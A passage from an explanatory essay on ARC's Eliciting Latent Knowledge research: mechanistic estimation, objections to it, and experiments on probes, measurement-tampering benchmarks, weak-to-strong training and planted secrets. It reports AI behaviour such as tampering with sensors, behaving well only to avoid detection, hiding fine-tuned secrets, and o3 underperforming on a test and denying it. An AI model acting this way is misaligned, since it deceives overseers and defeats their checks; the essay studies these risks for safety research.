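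This requirement is aimed at models that, like the human simulator, behave well on every input people have checked but badly on other inputs. A mechanistic estimator needs to identify what produced the good behavior.

ARC's first version of the principle, which had no context *c*, failed because the explanation could just contain the network's average output for the estimator *G* to copy. Adding the context fixes this because *G* now has to produce estimates for many contexts from the same explanation. A 40-bit context has about a trillion possible values, so an explanation the size of a billion-parameter network couldn't list an answer for each. This resembles a round of the builder–breaker game, except that the flaw is easy to verify and the repair is a precise change to a mathematical statement.

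A second version requires an algorithm that finds the explanation by observing training from the start, and that takes about as long as training does. If it needed exactly as much computation as training, the total would double. This is how ARC tries to meet the competitiveness requirement, which the counterexample about gradient descent and science relied on. People no longer need to learn everything the predictor knows, because the explanation can be as large and incomprehensible as the network.

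Observing training also addresses obfuscation, which ARC's backdoor results suggest can defeat inspection of a finished program. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's 2026 overview, explains that ARC wants to record new structure as training adds it to the weights, before anything can disguise it. ARC believes this is necessary for reliable detection but has not yet proved that it would be enough.

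### Results on untrained networks

The Alignment Research Center has made the most progress on networks whose weights are still random. Its 2026 paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a method for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer feeds into the next. The method calculates how each layer changes the statistical distribution of the inputs, without running the network on any actual input. It does this using cumulants, which are quantities such as means, variances and their counterparts for larger groups of variables.

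For a fixed number of layers and a suitable range of accuracies, the method needs less time than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions did better than sampling for computation budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes reaching the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. They still often took longer in practice because ARC hadn't optimized them for its hardware.

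The method also estimated, with an error below 30%, some probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could measure with a similar amount of computation. This is the result most relevant to rare catastrophes. ARC's earlier attempts on small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, were less successful. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, methods that used the network's internals did better than simple sampling but worse than more sophisticated methods that treated the network as a black box.

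Trained networks are a much harder case than random ones. A few low-order statistics describe each layer well when the weights are random, but training can make particular high-order relationships important, and a method that leaves them out may give a bad estimate. ARC compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, where you prove a claim for the first case and then show that each case implies the next. The missing inductive step is a way to update the explanation each time training changes the weights.

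*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which presents the method, conjectures that mechanistic estimation can match any other method if it also receives the training history. If so, one could predict how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play. The results on random networks provide little evidence for such a general claim, because random networks haven't learned any strategies.

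### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's replies

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* introduced three posts by David Matolcsi, who had worked there from October 2023 to January 2025. He left very skeptical of the main plan, though he thought it might still produce useful techniques. ARC supported his writing and recommended the posts to people who wanted to understand objections to its work.

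Matolcsi worried most about empirical regularities, facts that a model has picked up from its data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words usually occur together, and its weights contain no deeper reason. An explanation has to take some facts of this kind as given. But if it also took "the model behaves well when people ask it to" as given, it would miss a model that behaves well only to avoid detection. Matolcsi did not see how to separate the regularities that an explanation can take as given from those it has to explain.

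He also asked how an automatic search would decide what to explain. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity causes both. A search that rewards deeper explanations could end up rediscovering Newton's theory, which might take far more resources than training the model. It could then run out of resources before it explained anything related to deception. This is close to the old counterexample about gradient descent and science, except that an algorithm now produces the explanations.

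Another objection is that explanations can appeal to goals. We expect food on a shop's shelves because competent people have the job of putting it there, even if we don't know how they do it. We could similarly explain the SmartVault footage by saying that a competent AI has the goal of making the cameras show a diamond. This explanation works equally well whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras, so mechanistic anomaly detection would miss the theft. The human simulator poses almost exactly the same problem.

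In the second post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi adds that it was always somewhat unclear when an explanation would be good enough. ARC therefore planned to judge explanations by whether they could detect anomalies and estimate small probabilities.

One ARC researcher replied in 2025 that a formal theory of heuristic arguments, if developed well enough to apply to neural networks, would probably be useful even if the larger plan had to change. After further discussion, the researcher conceded that any realistic application to alignment would have to address the question of empirical regularities.

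ARC gave bolder answers in 2026, and now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system. For example, it no longer wants to treat the value of a chess queen as a brute fact, and thinks one should be able to deduce how much losing the queen reduces a program's chance of winning. ARC would need brute facts only for data from the outside world, and would prefer the simplest ones that account for the model's performance. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts should not select it.

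ARC also thinks it no longer has to choose which of a model's features to explain. A single explanation, about as large as the network, would describe all the structure the network has learned. The estimator would handle unimportant details by spending more time on questions that need more accurate answers. ARC still has to choose which facts about the outside world to learn, and it proposes learning those that help predict the model's performance.

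These replies make the plan clearer but also, as ARC acknowledges, more ambitious. Matolcsi responded that he was no longer close enough to the research to engage with them. ARC only partly answered the objection about goals. It agreed that if an AI builds another AI, nobody can assume the new one will be honest, and said it doesn't promise that its methods will solve this. This answer doesn't explain how to rule out an explanation in which the original AI's goal is to satisfy the cameras. Requiring the explanation to cover all computational structure might rule it out, because the explanation would then have to include how the AI achieves its goal, but ARC would first have to show that it can meet this requirement for a trained network.

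The obstacles are therefore only partly new. Explanations in terms of goals can fail in the same way as the human simulator, and a strategy can fail because finding explanations takes too many resources, just as doing science could. The difficulty with trained networks is different, because ARC hasn't yet worked out how to update the explanation during training and so has no finished method for a breaker to defeat. Success is also much easier to recognize there, since anyone can compare an estimate with the result of extensive sampling, at least for events common enough to sample.

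### Where this leaves ELK

Mechanistic anomaly detection was the part of the new program most directly connected to ELK, and ARC has mostly put it aside. The Alignment Research Center overview lists it as optional and says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Its author couldn't describe how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could.

ARC's current plan has a different order. ARC would first record structure during training, then use it to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, and finally train the model to reduce that estimate. This requires a definition of catastrophe, or more generally of good behavior, that a capable model can't exploit. *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that a model smarter than its catastrophe detector could find ways to fool it. The 2026 overview describes the same problem as distinguishing making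 the world good from making the user think it is good, and calls this the most neglected part of the agenda.

So the original counterexample still applies to a part of the plan that ARC has postponed. Even a perfect estimate of how often a detector will raise an alarm isn't enough if the model can steal the diamond without setting it off. ARC believes its methods can eventually address this too. Christiano still expects explanations to help define what training should reward, but he wrote in 2026 that ARC had spent little time on the idea recently. He thought finding explanations at all would probably be the main difficulty.

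The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not declared ELK solved or impossible. On its website, ARC still directs readers to the ELK report for an explanation of its broader agenda and calls mechanistic explanations the most promising approach to it. ARC regards ELK as an open problem that it hopes to solve by working on a more basic one. Its change of course is evidence that its researchers no longer expected to find a good reporter by inventing one penalty after another. It is weaker evidence that no such penalty exists, because ARC also changed course for the concrete problems and the way to measure progress that competing with sampling gave it, which it had lacked before.

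Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes the program as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon (here, training the network), and he gives this less than even odds. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarizes a November 2026 interview in which Christiano said no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Christiano had also said that if ARC's approach fails, there is a significant chance of finding that out within 6 to 12 months.

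## Experiments on whether trained models behave like the counterexamples

A theoretical counterexample shows that training could produce a bad reporter. How often it does depends on the models, the data and the method, and only experiments can measure that. Experimenters need to know the right answers to score a reporter, but ELK is about questions whose answers nobody can check. Most experimenters therefore use hard questions whose answers they know, withhold those answers during training, and then use them to test what the reporter learned.

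### Probes on models trained to give false answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned (further trained) language models to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name Bob appears. For example, when asked under Bob's name whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, a model says yes whenever the city is east of Greenwich, so it places Sydney in the north and New York in the south. They made 12 datasets of this kind and fine-tuned eight models on each, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

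The reporter was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations in one layer. In the main experiment, the researchers trained the probe only on the easiest quarter of the questions, asked under Alice's name, and tested it on the hardest quarter, asked under Bob's. Predicting the truth and predicting the model's output would fit the training data equally well, because the model's answers under Alice's name are true. A probe that had learned to predict the output would repeat Bob's mistakes in the test.

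Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A probe that had learned Bob's mistakes scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on correct labels under Alice's name scored 0.87. The best method trained on easy questions scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between those two scores. It recovered 89% of the gap when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

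The probes mostly found the truth, although nothing in their labels required it. The share of the gap they closed varied by subject, from 92% for hemispheres to 40% for science questions. It also varied by layer, and probes on later layers sometimes predicted the model's false output instead. Mallen and colleagues avoided this by using the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well on Alice's easy questions as the best probe from any layer. A builder could apply this rule without an answer key, but the researchers had the key when they noticed that middle layers worked better.

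The experiment favored the probes in another way. The same fine-tuning that taught the models Bob's mistakes also rewarded them for correct answers under Alice's name, so it was useful for them to represent the truth in exactly the form the questions asked about. The results show that a model's activations can still contain the true answer when its output is false, but not what happens when the model's knowledge doesn't take such a convenient form.

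### A diamond vault written in Python

The closest experimental copy of the SmartVault is in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, Redwood Research, 2023). Each example is a short Python program that creates a vault containing a diamond, then carries out one to four actions by a protector and three to five by a robber. Three measurements replace the cameras: the highest shine of anything in the vault, the highest hardness of anything in the vault, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond".

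In one program, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the vault's functions so that they always report a diamond's shine and print a diamond in the description. The robber then takes the real diamond, and all three measurements are positive. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, as opposed to a real positive, where the measurements are positive and the diamond is there.

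The predictor was a 350-million-parameter code model trained to predict the measurements, and it reached an AUROC of 0.97. The reporter could learn from 5,000 trusted programs, where the measurements always matched the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% were fake positives. It never received the true answers for the untrusted programs. It had to give real positives higher scores than fake ones.

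Roger and colleagues also built three less literal datasets. For the first, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has a profit target and sometimes plans to deceive its auditor. GPT-4 also judged what the auditor would find and whether the money was really there. In the second, the task is to determine whether a text has a certain property, such as technical content, and the measurements come from a version of the text that another model edited according to a list of such properties. In the third, the task is to determine whether a program is correct, and test cases serve as the measurements.

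| Dataset | Predictor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 350 million parameters | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about profit targets | 1.4 billion | The best technique beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | 7 billion | The best technique beat the baselines but fell well short of a probe trained on true answers |
| Program correctness | 2 billion | No technique beat the baselines |

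It is unclear how well the techniques worked on the diamond programs. Roger and colleagues write in their discussion of the results that none came close to a probe trained on the true answers, but their summary table shows four that did.

The stories produced the clearest failure. The nearest equivalent of ARC's baseline strategy was a probe trained on the finished predictor's activations using only trusted examples. On the stories, its AUROC was well below 0.5, which means it usually scored fake positives above real ones. A probe trained on the true answers was almost perfect, so the activations did contain the information needed to distinguish real positives from fake ones.

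Christiano helped design the technique that did best on the stories and the text properties. It looks for failed tampering. If the shine measurement is positive and the hardness measurement is negative, somebody has probably interfered with one of them. A probe trained to recognize such cases may also recognize tampering that made every measurement falsely positive. This relies on hidden tampering resembling visible tampering, an assumption ARC had already rejected for the worst case.

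In the text-property and program-correctness datasets, failed tampering leaves no strong evidence behind. Roger and colleagues consider this a serious lack of realism, but under ARC's rules a world without such evidence is a legitimate test case. Both positions are reasonable, since Roger and colleagues wanted methods that would often catch tampering, while ARC wanted one that always would. Even so, Roger and colleagues expected their techniques to fail badly in some important cases. They also generated their programs from hand-written templates, without the kind of search for ways to deceive the reporter that the SmartVault's planner would carry out.

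### Students that copy their supervisor's mistakes

A human simulator reproduces the labelers' mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested for this at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, by replacing the human labelers with a small language model. The experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels, and let it label new examples, mistakes included.
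2. Fine-tune a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels, as a ceiling.

They measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also be right 60% of the time, so it would recover none of the gap.

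The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much training computation as the smallest. Students did better than their supervisors almost everywhere, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the supervisor was only slightly weaker and almost nothing when it was very weak. In predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10%.

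The students did copy mistakes. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a student that is always right agrees with it 70% of the time. These students agreed with their supervisors more often than their supervisors were right, which is possible only if they shared some of the errors. In the ChatGPT task, students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the training data. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, plain training on these labels should make the student imitate its supervisor perfectly. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about learnable mistakes suggests the same for any student that scores as high as possible on the flawed labels.

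Yet larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, though they had more capacity to do so. The researchers suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting other models' errors, at least when fine-tuning data is scarce. The result is the opposite of what one would fear from the human simulator, which should be easier for a more capable model to run.

Burns and colleagues also tried a regularizer, a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers even where they contradict the labels. It raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. In a few cases, the student ended up closer to the truth than to the labels it had learned from. The regularizer slightly hurt smaller students, and no method worked in all three settings.

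These results probably understate how likely imitation would be with human labelers, for two reasons that Burns and colleagues give. First, future models will know a great deal about how people think, while a student may have no ready-made model of how a smaller network errs. Second, the students had read human text containing many correct answers of the kind they had to give, so their knowledge may have been unusually easy to bring out. The researchers also checked their methods against the true answers many times during development, though they set aside GPT-4 and about half the language tasks until the end.

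### Training on the model's own labels

If supervisors make mistakes that students copy, a builder can try to do without supervisors. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, searched for a set of labels that a model itself finds coherent. Their search maximizes

*U* = α·*P* − *I*,

where *P* measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, *I* counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two. Two different answers to the same arithmetic problem can't both be correct, for example, so marking both "true" counts as a contradiction. The search begins with about eight random labels and then adds or changes one at a time. The researchers fine-tune the model on the result.

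This worked much better than contrast-consistent search, which relies on consistency alone. When judging solutions to mathematics problems, a Llama model trained on its own labels was right 77.0% of the time, compared with 78.1% for one trained on correct labels and 67.0% for contrast-consistent search. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions, the figures were 90.9%, 92.0% and 63.0%, respectively.

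Another test comes closer to a question that labelers can't answer. The model saw two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to decide which one the man wrote. Five human annotators got about 60% of the test pairs right. The model got 79.7% when trained on its own labels and 80.5% when trained on correct labels, which came from the bloggers' descriptions of themselves. A reporter that simulated the annotators would have scored about 60%, so the model trained on its own labels wasn't simulating them.

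The method can only find concepts that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems, where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to infer this preference, and its labels were no better than guesses. For ELK, the worry is that "what people believe" may also be a prominent concept. On TruthfulQA, the labels favored the truth over popular errors, but well-informed people believe the truth there too, so we can't tell from this result whether the method found truth or expert opinion.

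Later tests were less encouraging for this kind of approach. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) examined prompting and probing methods, including some that train on easy questions with the aim of generalizing to hard ones. All of them performed worse when the data contained a very prominent feature other than truth, and some also did worse when the training data was unbalanced. They were often overconfident on questions about values, which the paper used as an example of tasks with no answer to find. Combining several predictors helped with some misleading features but did not solve the problem. The paper concludes that earlier, tidier datasets may have made such methods look better than they are.

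### Secrets planted by researchers

A model may also know something and decline to tell. To test whether an auditor can find out anyway, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, fine-tuned three kinds of models to use a fact and deny knowing it:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it, as in the game Taboo.
- One follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, for example to answer in three sentences, without revealing what the instruction is.
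- One answers questions in a way that fits a user of a particular sex, but claims not to know the user's sex.

The auditor was a smaller language model that had to guess the secret. As a baseline, it saw only a prompt and the audited model's reply. The most effective techniques didn't use the audited model's internals. In one, the researchers wrote the start of a sentence stating the secret and let the model finish it. Methods of this kind succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's sex when the question asked for the secret directly. They did much worse on the Taboo word because fine-tuning had strongly suppressed it. Asking for the word in another language helped.

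Techniques that read the activations also improved on the baseline in most settings, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the secret may not appear in the activations at all. How well these techniques worked also depended on how the researchers planted the secret. In an earlier draft, they worked unrealistically well on Taboo because the training data was nearly all about the secret word, which left traces throughout the model. The effect went away when the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation.

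These experiments test whether a model can hide a fact, whereas the human simulator fails to translate one. Everyone involved has a word for "gold" and for the user's sex, so an auditor who sees the right word among the model's internal predictions doesn't need to translate it. Cywiński and colleagues also warn that secrets a model acquires during long and varied training may be more spread out and harder to find. Models do conceal things without anyone deliberately training them to. The paper cites a case where OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional test of its abilities and then denied it.

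### Models that describe activations in words

The systems that most resemble ARC's reporter are language models that read another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) trained such models, called oracles, to answer questions about the activations in plain language. The training data was of several kinds, including examples in which the oracle predicts the text around an activation, and adding more kinds consistently improved the answers. Given the activations of a model fine-tuned to play Taboo, an oracle named the secret word, "tree", and described the model's goal.

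But an oracle can give good answers for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes an oracle that reconstructs the text the model was reading and answers from that text alone, much as the human simulator does with the predicted footage. For example, if a user has written a long complaint about a late train, an oracle could report that the model represents the user as annoyed when it has only guessed this from the complaint. To test whether an oracle does more than this, researchers need facts that the activations contain and the text doesn't. Planted secrets suit this test, provided the hints in the text don't give them away.

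Researchers at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which need no labeled questions. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains that one model describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards both models for an accurate reconstruction. This method is close to the most popular winning idea in ARC's contest, a reporter whose answers are useful to another AI.

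ARC objected to those entries because false answers can carry hidden information. The autoencoders' descriptions do contain demonstrably false claims about the model's input text, and more training doesn't make these claims rarer. The reward doesn't penalize a false sentence as long as the second model can still reconstruct the activation. This confirms that a description can be useful without being true, but it isn't evidence of a hidden code, since ordinary guesswork would produce the same kind of false claims.

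How training starts may also matter. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that training was unstable at first, so the developers began by fine-tuning both models on Claude's summaries of the preceding text. The earliest descriptions are therefore roughly what a reader of the text would write, and anything such a reader would miss has to come from the later training with the reward.

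Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the autoencoders' descriptions could bring out latent knowledge, show whether a hint had misled the model, and expose a fabrication that the model had not admitted. Every score improved early in training, but some got worse when training went on for long. Burns and colleagues saw the same pattern when their student models trained too long on a weak supervisor's labels. In both cases, the training target is only a substitute for the truth, so a model can keep improving on the target after it has stopped getting more truthful. Bazzani and Mossing also found that several changes, including using multiple layers and positions at once, improved the results and reduced the number of false claims.

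*Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes training a second persona inside the model to disclose the first one's latent knowledge. This is meant to work because the second persona has direct access to the model's internal states, and because models in earlier studies explained their own computations better than other models could. The ELK counterexamples apply to this method with little change, since if people reward the second persona only on cases they can check, it could learn to report what they would believe.

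### Which experiments involve questions nobody can check

The researchers had to score the answers, so all of these experiments use questions that can be checked. The experiments differ in how well they imitate uncheckable questions.

| Study | What the reporter had to do without | How the researchers knew the answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues | Labels for hard questions and for contexts with false output | Public facts and arithmetic | Generalization, with planted mistakes |
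| Roger and colleagues | True labels wherever tampering was possible | They ran the programs or asked GPT-4 | Generalization to hidden tampering |
| Burns and colleagues | A supervisor as capable as the student | Existing datasets | Generalization beyond a weaker labeler |
| Wen and colleagues | All outside labels | Existing datasets and bloggers' self-descriptions | Generalization, in one task beyond human accuracy |
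| Cywiński and colleagues | The model's cooperation | They planted the secret | Recovery of planted knowledge |
| Karvonen and colleagues, Taboo test | The model's cooperation | They planted the secret | Recovery of planted knowledge |

The blog-post task is the only one here where the researchers measured people doing badly and the reporter doing well. Even in that task, people fully understand the answer once they are told it, and they can read the text that contains the evidence.

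Success in any of these experiments can't refute a barrier, because under the worst-case standard a strategy is defeated if it fails in even one plausible world. Even if the probes of Mallen and colleagues recovered 100% of the gap in all 96 models, the breaker could still describe another plausible model in which they fail.

A failure is more useful to the breaker, because nobody can call a world implausible after it has happened. In the stories about profit targets, training on trusted examples produced a reporter that rated the fakes above the real cases. But a failure counts as a counterexample only if the model contains the knowledge that the reporter fails to report. The stories meet this condition, because a probe trained on the true answers was almost perfect. Program correctness is much weaker evidence, because the model was poor at predicting both the test results and the true answers.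 Roger and colleagues think this is the main reason their techniques failed there.

An observed failure shows only that the tested strategy fails. On the same stories and with the same predictor, a probe that looked for failed tampering did much better than the probe trained only on trusted examples. Establishing a barrier would require an argument that also covers untested strategies.

### Whether real networks resemble the assumed predictor

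The experiments also bear on the assumption that ARC's counterexamples rely on most, that the predictor is far larger than any human model of the world and has no short translation into human terms. For the facts that Mallen and colleagues tested, the translation was very short, often just a weighted sum of one layer's activations. The share of the gap that their probes recovered also increased with the ability of the underlying model, whereas the counterexample to complexity penalties depends on translation getting harder as the predictor grows.

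However, this evidence comes from a narrow range of models, the largest of which had 12 billion parameters. All of them learned by predicting text that people wrote, which encourages models to learn human concepts. The questions were also about things like cities and sums. A predictor that learns from raw sensor data and discovers regularities nobody has described is less likely to organize its knowledge in human terms. Burns and colleagues similarly warn that superhuman knowledge may be harder to elicit because no person has ever displayed it.

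ARC replied to the charge of oversimplification by arguing that even a messy predictor would probably do something like inference in a Bayes net, among other things. Christiano and colleagues added that it would be odd if a method worked on real predictors but failed on the simple Bayes-net predictor. They doubted that messiness would make honesty easier to train, and expected that work on messier predictors would eventually need experiments.

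This is a good answer to someone who objects to Bayes nets as such, but a weaker one to someone who objects to the enormous gap between the predictor's net and the human's, because a network can do this kind of inference with variables that people would recognize. So far, experiments have mostly found recognizable variables where researchers looked for them. But researchers tend to look for things they already have words for, so such findings are likely whatever else the network contains.

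The results also cast some doubt on the idea that the messiness of real training never helps the builder. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, and middle layers kept the true answer when the output was false. Neither effect follows from the Bayes-net test case, which suggests that the test case leaves out features of real training that affect which reporter is learned. A builder still can't rely on these effects under the worst-case standard, because nobody knows why they occur or whether they would persist in a stronger model.

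A more direct test would need a predictor trained on something other than human text, in a world where researchers can compute the facts. Using ARC's example of the Game of Life, researchers could train networks of increasing size to forecast cell counts, label the objects only in simple scenes, and measure whether a reporter identifies them correctly in scenes where the counts are misleading. If translation became steadily harder as the networks grew, that would be some evidence from trained networks for the assumption behind the counterexamples to complexity penalties. If it stayed easy, a builder would have grounds to ask the breaker for a more detailed story.

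## How far an informal barrier should lower confidence in a research agenda

If the recipe of simulating the labeling process is sound, no strategy that relies on labels alone solves ELK in the worst case. This doesn't show that ELK has no worst-case solution, because another family of strategies might contain one. Whether researchers should keep working on ELK also depends on what else the work might produce and what they could be doing instead.

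The halting problem shows how different these claims can be. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program eventually stops. But *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible* (2009) points out that it is easy to see that most real programs stop, for example because they repeat each step a fixed number of times. Microsoft's Terminator project had good success in finding out whether real programs could hang. Nancy Lynch, in a passage reproduced in *What good are impossibility results*, expects most engineers to keep working on a task after someone has proved it impossible. She attributes this to their goals usually being somewhat flexible, rather than to obstinacy.

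### Ruling out a family

Let *p* be the probability that a worst-case solution exists, and let *m* be the probability that a particular family contains one if any family does. We can call *m* the family's share of the hope. Before anyone examines the family, the probability that it contains a solution is *pm*. If a barrier rules this out, the remaining possibilities have a total probability of 1 − *pm*, and a solution exists in *p*(1 − *m*) of that. The new probability is therefore

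*p*′ = *p*(1 − *m*) / (1 − *pm*).

If we start from Christiano's 2021 estimate of 50%, a solution exists in 50 of 100 possible worlds. If *m* is 0.6, the family contains a solution in 30 of those 50. The barrier rules out these 30 worlds, which leaves 70, and 20 of the 70 have a solution. The probability falls to about 29%. If *m* is 0.2, the barrier rules out only 10 worlds and the probability falls to about 44%.

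An informal barrier may also be wrong. Suppose it is 70% likely to be sound and provides no evidence if it isn't. With *m* = 0.6, the new probability is 0.7 × 0.29 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 35%. The last column of the table shows the same correction for other starting points.

| Probability of a solution before | Family's share of the hope | After a certain barrier | After a barrier that is 70% likely to be sound |
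|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 44% | 46% |
| 50% | 0.6 | 29% | 35% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 9% | 21% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 62% | 67% |
| 25% | 0.6 | 12% | 16% |

However large the family is, a barrier that is 70% likely to be sound can't lower confidence from 50% to less than 15%, assuming that an unsound barrier, which has a 30% chance, would leave confidence at 50%. That limit may be too high, because a flawed argument often still shows that most members of a family fail, which should lower confidence somewhat.

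The share *m* has to be estimated before the barrier is known, since people easily convince themselves afterwards that they never expected much from an idea that failed. It also differs between people. Someone who expected debate to solve ELK would give label-only strategies a large share, and should lose more confidence from the same argument than someone who gave them a small share because they saw from the start that two reporters fit correct labels equally well.

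The calculation may wrongly treat the other families as unaffected. If the reason for the failure also applies to half of the hope placed in them, the effective share is 0.8 instead of 0.6, and a barrier known to be real lowers confidence in the agenda to 17% instead of 29%. This is another reason to define a family by what makes its members fail.

### A year without progress

A lack of progress is a different kind of evidence, because people can observe it without an argument for why strategies fail. In December 2021, Christiano gave a 50% chance that a solution existed and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. If major progress is possible only when a solution exists, these estimates imply a 25% chance of a solution without major progress that year and a 50% chance of no solution. A year without major progress would therefore lower the probability of a solution from 50% to 25/75,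 or one third.

That would make one disappointing year almost as significant as a proof that eliminated 60% of the hope, which seems too much. The assumption is at fault because ARC also hoped for a clear account of why ELK is hard, which could appear even if no solution exists. If major progress were equally likely with or without a solution, its absence would leave the estimate at 50%. If its chance were 35% with a solution and 15% without, which still averages 25%, the estimate would fall to 43%. ARC also moved to studying explanations during 2022, so it spent only part of that year on the original search.

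Repeating the calculation for later years makes the problem worse. If every year had a 50% chance of progress in each world with a solution, five years without progress would reduce the estimate to 3%. But suppose people would find the solution within a year in half of those worlds, and only after decades in the other half. The chance of progress in the first year is still 25%, and the estimate again falls to one third, but then it stays there. Real searches are probably between these two cases, because people try the easier ideas first.

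### What a failed search is evidence for

Philosophers of science have also studied failed searches, but as possible evidence for a theory. Physicists can't yet test string theory directly, but some of them trust it partly because nobody has found another theory that does the same job. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) asked whether failing to find alternatives to a theory makes it more probable that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations.

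Their model has four variables. *T* means that the theory is adequate, and *F* means that scientists have looked for an alternative and found none. *Y* is the number of alternatives that exist. *D* is the difficulty of finding one, which includes the limits of the scientists' abilities and equipment. The main assumptions are:

- *Y* and *D* are independent.
- Once we know *Y*, learning *F* doesn't change the probability of *T*.
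- More alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
- More alternatives never make it more likely that the theory is adequate.

Write *yᵢ* for the probability of *i* alternatives, *dⱼ* for the probability of difficulty *j*, *tᵢ* for the probability that the theory is adequate given *i* alternatives, and *fᵢⱼ* for the probability of failure given *i* and *j*. Then

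P(*T* and *F*) − P(*T*)P(*F*) = Σ *dⱼ* *yᵢ* *yₖ* (*tᵢ* − *tₖ*)(*fᵢⱼ* − *fₖⱼ*),

where the sum runs over every *j* and every pair *i* < *k*. Neither bracket can be negative, so the sum is positive as long as both brackets are positive in at least one case that has some probability. A failed search therefore supports the theory.

To apply this to ELK, we can let *Y* be the number of strategies that work and ask how much a failed search raises the probability that *Y* is zero. The main complication, as Dawid and colleagues show, is that a failed search also supports the explanation that the problem is too hard for present science, and may support that explanation more strongly than it supports the theory.

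Suppose, as an illustration, that there is a 50% chance that a solution exists and, independently, a 50% chance that the search is hard. The search always fails if there is no solution. If there is one, an easy search fails 20% of the time and a hard one 90%. After a failure, the probability that no solution exists rises from 50% to 65%, and the probability that the search is hard rises from 50% to 61%. For someone who started out 90% confident that a solution exists, the same failure raises the probability of no solution only from 10% to 17%, but it raises the probability of a hard search from 50% to 76%. Optimists can therefore reasonably interpret the same failures as a sign of difficulty, and their disagreement with pessimists can persist for a long time.

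The theorem doesn't depend on the first assumption, since *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014) proves a more general version without it. How much a failed search matters is more controversial. Tushar Menon argued that it has a significant effect only with implausible initial probabilities for *Y*. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replied that suitable probabilities are plausible in a successful research field. The earlier paper had suggested basing these probabilities on the record of similar theories, and warned that philosophical theories have no such record.

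Alignment theory has hardly any finished problems from which to build a track record. Christiano draws instead on theoretical computer science, where people surprisingly often solve a problem or learn why they can't. That comparison helps only to the extent that ELK resembles the problems in that field, and he admits in *My research methodology* that the alignment problem is far less precisely stated.

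Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof can't persuade empiricists unless they already accept that non-empirical evidence can support a theory. This objection matters less for ELK, where the question is whether people can find a working strategy. Failed attempts are direct evidence about that, even if weak, whereas a failed search for rivals to string theory is only indirect evidence about the physical world.

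### Which assumption to give up

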